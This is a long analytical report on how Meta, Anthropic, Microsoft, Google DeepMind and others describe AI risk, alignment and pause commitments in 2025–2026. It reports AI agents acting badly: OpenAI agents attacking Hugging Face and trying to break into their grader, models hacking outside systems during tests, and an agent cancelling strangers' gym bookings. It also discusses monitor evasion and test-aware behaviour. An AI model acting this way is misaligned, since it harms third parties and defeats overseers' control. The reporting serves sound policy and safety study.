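# Conflicting messages about AI risk from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers

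## What the companies disagree about

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable or nearly the most capable AI models, give governments conflicting accounts of how dangerous those models may become. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a coordinated slowdown. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on X that each lab had the responsibility and the incentive to keep its own models safe and did not need a joint slowdown to do so, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

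Much of the disagreement between the two companies is about who should act and how. Their statements do not establish that one company thinks AI is dangerous and the other does not, but a minister who reads both may conclude this, partly because the companies use the same terms, but not always in the same sense.

### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking, which is the difficult part. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, so developers have to infer from tests what it will do in situations they never tested. A model that behaves well only under observation would pass those tests without being aligned. Zuckerberg (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) do what their users ask. Customers can see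 whether an agent does this, but they are badly placed to see what it would do unobserved.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale, either through misuse or through loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Misuse can happen without loss of control, because a model can faithfully obey a terrorist. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that preventing misuse depends on the safeguards developers install and test, while preventing loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

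People in the industry can now cite an incident when they discuss loss of control. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned them and that were irrelevant to their task, and they tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same motives. He forecast that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

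Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. It matters to the dispute because it shortens the time people have to examine one generation of models before the next arrives, and people may do less and less of the work. Amodei wrote in September that the cycle was starting across the industry. By the end of November the British government was using the term too. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, described a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself in ways people can neither fully understand nor be sure of controlling.

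An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does, are available for anyone to download and change. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model at any time, but once it publishes the parameters, it can do neither for the copies already in circulation. Users who customise a copy may leave it with few guardrails. Meta has long been the American company most associated with releasing models this way. Rules that assume a single company controls access to a model are poorly suited to such releases, and *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) found proponents of open weights far less keen on outside governance than the Western frontier developers were.

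### Four questions under one name

People who argue about "AI risk" may be arguing about how large the risk is, how hard alignment is, who is responsible for safety, or which policy follows. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the others, though they often talk as if it did.

The size of the risk from AI and the difficulty of alignment are separate questions. The risk could be modest even if alignment is very hard, as long as developers reliably refrain from building what they cannot align. If alignment turns out to be easy, misuse could still make the risk large, as could a developer who skips the alignment work in a hurry. Amodei makes a version of this point when he rejects the picture of AI as a dice roll with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the choices of developers and governments determine the size of the risk. If so, a single figure for it is hard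 to interpret without knowing which choices the forecaster assumed.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control." On this view, solving alignment would not settle whether humans can control AI.

Zuckerberg thinks each lab must see to its own safety, partly because labs face "significant liability" when their models cause harm. But liability is itself a matter of law, and enforcing it requires courts and someone who can prove what the model did. A person could agree with him that the labs are responsible and still want a statute that spells out their duties.

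In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed about the risks of AI but disagreed about what to do about them. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out a plan for regulating frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote about cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats that might soon follow, and the need to keep control of systems that improve themselves. He was confident that people could deal with the technical risks, but only if they gave themselves enough time, which he thought they were not doing. Amodei's essays similarly argue that the risks are serious, that AI can be built safely, and that time is short. The two men differ very little on the size of the risk or the difficulty of alignment.

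But they wanted different kinds of regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans. Amodei wanted a federal body like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US. It would have the power to block a model's release from the day it was set up. Hassabis wanted something like FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves under federal supervision. Industry would pay for most of it, and labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testing would become compulsory for the US market once the method had proved itself. Until then, the final word would rest with an institution that labs could decline to use.

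Amodei does not think alignment is much harder than Hassabis thinks it is, though an official who saw only the two blueprints might guess that he does. Agreement on policy can also mislead. Zuckerberg and Amodei both favour independent evaluators, but that is weak evidence that they agree about what the evaluators would find.

### Where the other companies stand

Google DeepMind's position has moved little since July. Hassabis, who has since become its chair and is also chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, backed the direction of Amodei's September proposal. His framework already allowed the standards body to coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs if it judged one necessary. The framework would apply only to models above a capability threshold, whether open or closed and whatever their country of origin. On 30 November he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy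 Burnham, for an international pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. In his July essay, he wrote that nobody knows for sure what will happen and that "even the experts disagree."

Microsoft's position is less clear-cut. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said in an interview on 30 November that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026), and he told Axios that there was no path forward without regulation. In September, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct that ranks containing, controlling and aligning superintelligent systems among the greatest challenges humanity has faced (MediaPost, *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026). Yet Suleyman is dismissive of estimates of the probability of doom. When Herrera asked him about an estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment,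 Evan Hubinger, that AI has a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity, he called it "not really a helpful frame" (*Microsoft AI chief*, 2026). A year earlier, he had said that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement and should do so, though he conceded that it was difficult to manage (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). That is compatible with his later refusal to build AI that can't be aligned if the pursuit was always conditional on control, but the emphasis has plainly changed. Microsoft and Anthropic both call alignment hard, but they disagree about which methods help. Suleyman thinks Anthropic is making the problem worse, and says that the way it trains Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, 2026).

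The position of Elon Musk's xAI, which ABC News calls SpaceXAI, is harder to determine. Musk praised Hassabis's framework in July and backed Amodei's call in September, and Martindale counts xAI's leadership among those asking for governance from outside the companies. Then Zuckerberg published his post, which argues against much of what Amodei had proposed, and Musk replied "cool," according to *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026) from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). One can reconcile these endorsements with some effort, but they are too brief to show how difficult Musk thinks alignment is. VandeHei and Allen's round-up of what the leading labs said on and around 30 November contains nothing new from him.

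Nvidia differs from the others because its main business is selling the chips that other companies use to train their models. In September, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the safety worries "made up," in Martindale's account, and said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. 澎湃新闻 reports his reasoning that the industry needs no new laws or regulation because safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one. But calling safety an engineering problem only identifies who should work on it. It doesn't establish how hard the problem is or rule out regulation, since aviation safety is also an engineering problem and is heavily regulated.

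Quiroz-Gutierrez places Zuckerberg closer to Huang than to Amodei. This is fair on policy but less convincing on the size of the risk, because Zuckerberg's own statements suggest he thinks the danger is real. He said that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and he named restraint on recursive self-improvement as one of the best ways to develop the technology safely.

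### Why officials depend on the companies' accounts

A government can require evidence about a new drug or aircraft before it reaches the public. As of late 2026, the United States has no legally binding equivalent for frontier AI. The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen noted two months later that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

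Outsiders cannot use the companies' strongest models. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, saying that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. If the worrying behaviour appears first in unreleased models, the staff who run them see it first, and a regulator who tests only public products is looking at older technology.

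On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis. According to the British Prime Minister's Office, he asked both what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace, and what governments should do. He planned to ask Altman the same questions. The questions are sensible, but the people answering them run the companies that any new rules would bind.

Burnham was also advised by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the institute wrote to him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems. Among the statements from those days on how hard alignment is, this one deserves particular attention because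 the institute has no model to sell. But a lack of proof that the methods will work on stronger systems is not evidence that they will fail. The institute also still needs the companies' cooperation. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which suggests that the government cannot simply inspect their systems without permission.

Expertise is as scarce as access. Hassabis expected that his proposed standards body would need substantial funds, mostly from industry, to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. He also expected it to write its first tests in consultation with the labs and only later develop its own, which the labs could not see in advance. So even a purpose-built regulator would begin by learning from the companies it was meant to check. Amodei proposes embedding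 outside evaluators in the labs, with the same access as employees, to examine the training process as well as the finished model. Suleyman told Herrera that labs had floated that idea for years, and that they would still have to find a neutral third party and agree on what embedded evaluation means in practice.

Outsiders can check some kinds of claims more easily than others. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but the result alarmed cryptographers enough that an emergency review group formed. They could judge the mathematics without access to the models. To judge a claim that the same models are aligned, they would have needed that access, and probably also the training records and a lot of time to study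 both.

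## Meta's statements and conduct

Until 2025, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was the person at the company best known for talking about AI risk. He had founded its AI research laboratory in 2013 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI as a threat to humanity were "preposterously ridiculous." Most of his reasons for saying so differ from the ones Zuckerberg gives now.

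### LeCun's scientific case

LeCun thought that current architectures were too limited to become dangerous in the way people feared. A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In talks he gave in 2023, LeCun assumed that each token has a probability *e* of making the answer unacceptable, that these errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. An answer of *n* tokens then stays acceptable with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, that probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and under 1% for 500. He also thought that systems trained on text understand the physical world less well than a cat does. He concluded that human-level machines would need a different design, and he compared working on their safety in 2023 to trying to make jet travel safe before anyone had built a turbojet.

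LeCun's arithmetic is right, but its assumptions do not hold for a model that checks and revises its own work. The Claude models that found a new attack on encryption standards in 2026 cannot have made an unrecoverable error every few hundred tokens. The argument was also only about timing, since LeCun was working on the design he expected to replace language models.

LeCun expected that engineers could give the replacement safe objectives. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine that predicts the outcome of each possible course of action, scores the outcomes with a cost module, and takes the course with the lowest cost. Designers would hard-wire part of the cost module, where they could put guardrails that learning could not alter. If injuring someone carries a high enough cost, the machine never picks a plan that it predicts will injure someone.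 LeCun also denied that a clever machine would want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave some animals a drive to dominate, and that intelligence alone does not produce one.

In a public exchange with LeCun that year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that engineers would build in safeguards and correct the objective as flaws appeared. That approach depends on the flaws appearing while people can still correct them. Someone also has to express "injury" as a quantity the machine can compute, which is a large part of what alignment researchers find hard.

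LeCun said in the same 2023 talks that language models could not be made controllable, so his confidence does not apply to the models Meta sells, and an official who cites it in support of today's agents is misapplying it. He also did not set company policy. A month after the BBC interview, Meta signed voluntary commitments at the White House that included attention to whether models could copy themselves. In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a start-up, and his statements since then do not indicate Meta's position.

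### The frameworks of 2025 and 2026

Meta published its first safety framework, a set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards or to a halt, in February 2025. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, partly because of Meta's method (Meta, 2025). Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, described how various actors might use a model to cause them, and then tested whether a given model would make that possible. Because every scenario began with somebody using the model to do harm, the framework did not cover a model acting against everyone's intentions. Meta wrote that it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks."

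The framework did require Meta to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. A model that gave attackers significant help but was not indispensable to them fell into the tier below, where Meta would not release it but could continue developing it. Even in the top tier, Meta would first look for other barriers between the scenario and a catastrophe. If it found any, it would revise the scenarios and test again.

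On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence," AI beyond human ability that helps individuals pursue their own goals. He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight, according to VentureBeat. He conceded that it would "raise novel safety concerns," as Fortune (2025) reported that day, and a second article in Fortune (2025) picked out his remark that Meta might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source." He did not name the concerns. If they were novel, though, the February framework had presumably missed them. The remark about open release was a concession too, because in February Meta had presented openness as a way to make models safer through outside scrutiny. (It also had commercial reasons to retreat from open weights.)

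Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's first framework on 7 April 2026 and added loss of control. Meta used the term only for cases in which people have no practical way to regain control and the system could do a lot in the real world. It focused on staff's ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it at work, both of which keep people in control today. Staff would be unable to evaluate a model if new capabilities arrived faster than they could test for them, or if the model recognised tests and behaved differently in them. The model could prevent monitoring by disabling the monitor or by adapting its behaviour to escape notice. Meta assumed that losing control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm.

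Meta set thresholds for concerns that alignment researchers have had for years. Stricter testing begins, for example, when a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Testers then check whether it can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta or evade monitoring, and they treat evasion as possible if they can't rule it out with reasonable confidence. Some pass marks are generous. For example, Meta would accept a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test it calls Agent Misalignment. If the second figure is a rate of misbehaviour, a model could misbehave in half the trials and still pass.

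| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| What puts a model in the top tier | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
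| Measure in the top tier | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Measure in the next tier | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Who decides on deployment | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

Meta's 2026 rules drop the word "stop", but the change is only partly a retreat. The 2025 rules already allowed Meta to resume development once it had found adequate mitigations. Under the 2026 rules, a halt is no longer the default response, but Meta may continue only after it has completed its risk assessments and validated its safeguards. The top tier is also easier to trigger in one respect, because a model now reaches it if further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, even if the model would not be indispensable. Meta judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the chief AI officer has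 the final say. Alexandr Wang took that title in 2025, when he arrived to lead the effort to build superintelligence, so the framework made one post responsible for both producing the models and approving them.

The new framework is weaker evidence of what Meta's leaders believe than it seems. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish such a framework, protect whistleblowers and report on the risks of using models internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. Meta might therefore have written much of the April framework regardless of what its leaders believed.

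### Zuckerberg's case in 2026

Zuckerberg explained his view in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. It came out days after the news that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). He complained that AI developers talk too much about doom, but he also listed keeping humanity in control of superintelligence among the concerns Meta was working on and gave the subject two sections.

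Zuckerberg rejected the hope of aligning one benevolent superintelligence, arguing that people want incompatible things, so no single system can be benevolent to everyone. He preferred to have as many agents as possible, each aligned with its own user and checking the others, and ideally built by several labs with different values. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he said, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others raised.

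Incompatible values are a good argument against a single AI that rules for everybody's benefit. But the lawyers keep the courts fair only if each is loyal to its client, and Amodei and others are asking whether developers can make an AI reliably loyal to anyone. Platformer complained that Zuckerberg was redefining safety as the distribution of power instead of control over the systems. This is a little unfair, since he did write that personal agents require a solution to alignment, but his reason for expecting one is weak. He argued that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so once billions of people use and scrutinise agents, the labs will have solved alignment with individuals' interests.

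The newsletter Sources found Zuckerberg's treatment of recursive self-improvement the most novel part of the essay. He wrote that any lab that does not let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself will fall behind. He also feared that one self-improving system might get 100 times more intelligence from each unit of power and come to outweigh everyone else combined. He proposed that labs devote enough computing power to self-improvement to stay competitive and commit the significant majority to people's own goals.

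Zuckerberg's own figure shows how much his plan leaves open. Suppose a lab gives 10% of its computing power to a self-improving system that becomes 100 times as efficient. That system would then have about 92% of the lab's effective computing power (10 units against 0.9), even though 90% of the hardware still serves people. The plan works if the efficiency gains reach people's agents almost at once. Zuckerberg thinks labs copy innovations within months, but a system that is rapidly improving itself could get far ahead in that time.

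### The September post and the Muse delay

On 15 September, Zuckerberg answered Amodei's proposal, without naming him, in a post on X that was much shorter and more commercial in its reasoning. He argued that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so labs have every reason to align them, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He added that Meta already used outside reviewers and that he wanted a larger and more diverse set of evaluators across the industry. Later that month he told NBC News that he saw "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" and no need for industrywide coordination, and that a lab that finds a problem should take whatever time it needs internally (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*).

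His evidence that labs do this was Muse, Meta's personal agent, which Meta delayed for several months to work on safety and security. ABC News quoted him as writing that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." Muse launched the week before the post, and Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, read the whole post as a plug for it.

The delay still counts for something, because Zuckerberg considers even a two-month lead in AI "incredibly valuable." If the delay happened for the reason he gives, Meta gave up something it valued. But companies postpone products for many reasons, and he published no account of what the staff found or fixed. He also described only a late release and did not say that Meta had paused training of the underlying models, which the kind of slowdown Amodei wants would affect. And an agent with access to people's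 messages and money needs good security to sell, so the delay shows that Meta will wait when doing so helps both safety and sales.

### Testing the argument from incentives

Zuckerberg concludes that market pressure and liability are enough without coordination. This follows only if users notice misalignment and the people an agent harms are its users or can at least sue. Damages also have to be large enough to change what labs do. Finally, the danger has to begin at release, because customers can't reject a product before they have it. Zuckerberg did not lay out the argument this way, and he might reject the last assumption.

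Users notice many failures, such as an agent booking the wrong flight. In its April framework, Meta planned to test for a kind they would miss, in which a model does what the user asked but also carries out a malicious task, so competently that nobody without a monitor would notice. Meta's best reply is that heavy use exposes rare failures. If an agent misbehaves once in a million tasks and people give it a billion tasks a day, it misbehaves a thousand times a day, and somebody will catch it. No laboratory could run that many tests. This works for random failures, but not for behaviour that a model reserves for circumstances that haven't come up yet. Zuckerberg has also promised a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information, where users would have to catch misconduct without Meta's help.

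Wide use is also weak evidence that a product serves its users. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to young users and misled consumers about the harm. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true, but people kept using the products during the years-long dispute.

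The harm an agent causes often falls on someone other than its user. 404 Media described an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the gym's reservation system and cancelled other people's bookings, yet it was aligned in Zuckerberg's sense. Tech Policy Press asked what happens when the user's own values include bullying or harassment. Zuckerberg has an answer to both cases, since he accepts legal and safety limits on what agents may do and expects potential victims to have capable agents of their own. Relying on victims' agents is plausible for software, because defenders can use the same models to find and patch vulnerabilities. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, and Zuckerberg seems to recognize this. For those, he proposed controls on physical materials and faster development of cures, and he called for humility because there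 are few precedents.

Liability is supposed to protect people who are not customers. The $18 billion shows that American law can extract a painful sum from Meta, though only after the products had been in use for more than a decade. Liability is further limited in catastrophes because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it bears at most a tenth of the cost, and its incentive to prevent the accident shrinks accordingly. Meta could reply that small accidents precede large ones, and that a lab which removes the causes of small lawsuits will remove the causes of disasters too. Like LeCun's reply to Russell, this argument depends on dangerous flaws first appearing in a form people can survive and correct.

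The assumption about release is the weakest, and Meta contradicts it in its own framework, where it wrote that loss of control may be about as likely with any type of deployment, including use inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke out during testing. Zuckerberg's best defence is that he never claimed unreleased models were safe. In the August essay he called labs that keep powerful models for themselves the most dangerous scenario, and he proposed that labs give the government versions of their models during training. That would let outsiders examine a model before customers have it, which is more than the market would do. His remedy at Meta is narrower. The independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This leaves training and internal use to management, and the directors sit on the board of a company that Zuckerberg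 controls. Otherwise, his answer to the danger of unreleased models is to release them widely, which helps prevent one company from monopolising a model but doesn't help if the company has already lost control of it.

Zuckerberg also claims that each lab can slow down alone. Many of his competitors think the disadvantage would be too great for any lab, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, every lab would prefer that all slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Zuckerberg replies that customers want safe products, so a careful lab recovers what it loses by slowing down. That is true of defects customers care about, but a lab that waits because of a danger its customers can't see gets no such return. Zuckerberg had himself described the dilemma a month earlier, when discussing self-improvement.

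Zuckerberg also wrote in August that if a self-improving system gave any indication of harmful behaviour, labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately." This is consistent with what he told NBC only if he accepts coordination in response to evidence of harm but not in advance of it. On this reading, he and Amodei disagree about whether such evidence exists yet. Amodei treats the attack on Hugging Face as a warning about control. Zuckerberg also mentioned Hugging Face in August, but as a company that had used open models to repair its security.

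### How far "dismissal" fits

In 2023 LeCun dismissed existential risk and gave arguments for doing so. Meta itself was less dismissive, since it was making commitments on dangerous capabilities at the time. In early 2025 the company took catastrophic misuse seriously enough to promise a halt in development, but it left out loss of control without arguing against it. In a letter that July, Zuckerberg conceded that there were new concerns. Meta's refusal that summer to sign the European Union's code of practice, like its campaign spending, shows that it opposes particular rules, which a company can do while believing in the risk.

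Meta has defined loss of control and set thresholds for it, so by 2026 it is wrong to say that the company dismisses the risk. It is misleading to say so of Zuckerberg, who dismisses the gloomy tone and the joint slowdown and ranks the risk below the concentration of power. He seems to expect alignment to be manageable, mainly because customers will demand it. He has offered no technical evidence that it is, and customer demand doesn't guarantee that engineers can achieve it.

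Readers also cannot tell from Meta's documents and posts what its leaders privately expect, or whether its staff follow the framework when a launch date is near. The people who worked on Muse during the delay know what they found and whether they fixed it. An official would learn more from their test results than from anything Zuckerberg has published.

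## Anthropic's statements and conduct

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, said publicly early on that it did not know how hard alignment would be. The fullest early account of its thinking is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published three months before LeCun's BBC interview. The company wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. To explain why, it compared people supervising a system more capable than themselves to a chess novice, who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

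### Three scenarios for alignment

Anthropic described the difficulty of alignment as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and divided it into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, the methods of 2023, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it to follow written principles, are already largely sufficient. The main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts of power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control or instill values in a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

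Anthropic said that if the optimists were right, its alignment work would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner, and it might turn to helping policymakers with the social effects. In the intermediate scenario, where it expected its research to matter most, it would look for safe ways to train powerful models and share those methods with other developers. If the pessimists were right, it would collect evidence that safety techniques fail and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. For a slightly less pessimistic scenario, it mentioned halting AI progress while safety research caught up.

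Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario is real, and it said that finding out would be hard because the most pessimistic scenario may look like the optimistic one until somebody builds a very powerful system. A model too weak to deceive its testers gets the same test results as an honest one, so several years of products that behaved safely are poor evidence about their successors. Anthropic concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This rule is cautious, but the company kept the decision about what evidence would be sufficient for itself and did not specify a standard.

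### The message in 2026

Amodei published four long essays on AI risk in 2026. His requests to governments changed a great deal between January and November, much more than his view of how hard alignment is.

In January, Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against "doomerism," meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He did not accept first-principles arguments that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, but he thought it was a real risk that would not be easy to address. He asked governments for limited rules because anything stricter would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today." He also acknowledged that people sceptical of the risks might be right.

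By June, Amodei thought the danger had arrived. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure laws, which Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois, were no longer enough. He wanted qualified third parties to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments would then be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism.

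His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a threat frontier models posed to cybersecurity. This is evidence about capability, since a model that is very good at breaking into computers is dangerous in the wrong hands even if it does exactly what it is told. Amodei wrote only that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind." Anthropic's position had moved in five months from limited rules to a power to block releases, but the June essay doesn't support the reading that this was because the company had found alignment harder than expected.

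The September essay relies partly on misalignment. One of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. Faster progress leaves less time for alignment work, but the problem itself could be just as hard as it was in January.

The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which bears more directly on difficulty. OpenAI's agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei argued that the attack was more than one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His forecast of catastrophic damage assumes that a future swarm will be more capable and about equally misaligned. That assumption could be wrong in either direction, since developers might fix the misalignment before then or a more capable swarm might hide it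 better, and one incident isn't enough to tell which.

He also explained why he hadn't wanted a slowdown earlier. He wrote that when campaigners called for a pause in 2023, models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is in effect an estimate of how difficult alignment is, although he didn't present it as one. If one or two years of work could make that much difference, the world is in something like Anthropic's intermediate scenario.

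His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this immediately and wanted governments to require it of its competitors. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

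In November, Amodei turned this into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He was also more definite about alignment, writing that the right choices could make the risks "very small" and that he believed it was possible to build AI safely. He added, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." So he now rejects the pessimistic scenario, which Anthropic had resolved in 2023 to keep treating as a real possibility. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks that good engineering and moderate caution solve most of the problems of today's systems, but doubts that they will be enough for superintelligence.

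### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic announced that it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment in September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the industry's first safety framework. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were in place.

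Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. TIME magazine reported that under the revised policy, the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. The revised policy puts more weight on disclosure, and Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. (The independent evaluator METR has since criticised one of these reports.)

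In June, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. According to a summary by Fudan University, the company wanted any pause to happen only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and there was a way to verify that they had.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Its models were then far from the dangerous levels, and it withdrew the promise as they got closer. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race they now use as an excuse. He says in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic did support state disclosure laws, but none of them would have required its competitors to pause.

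Meta removed the word "stop" from its framework less than two months after Anthropic's revision. The two companies described the danger to the public very differently, yet both weakened their commitments to halt. This suggests the commitments depended more on competition than on what either company believed about alignment.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic has still held back several times since February. Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* that the company kept Mythos from release for four months and turned away customers under Chinese control. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic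 had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The six-week delay Amodei announced that day applies to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Pretraining of the next Claude model was due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance capabilities.

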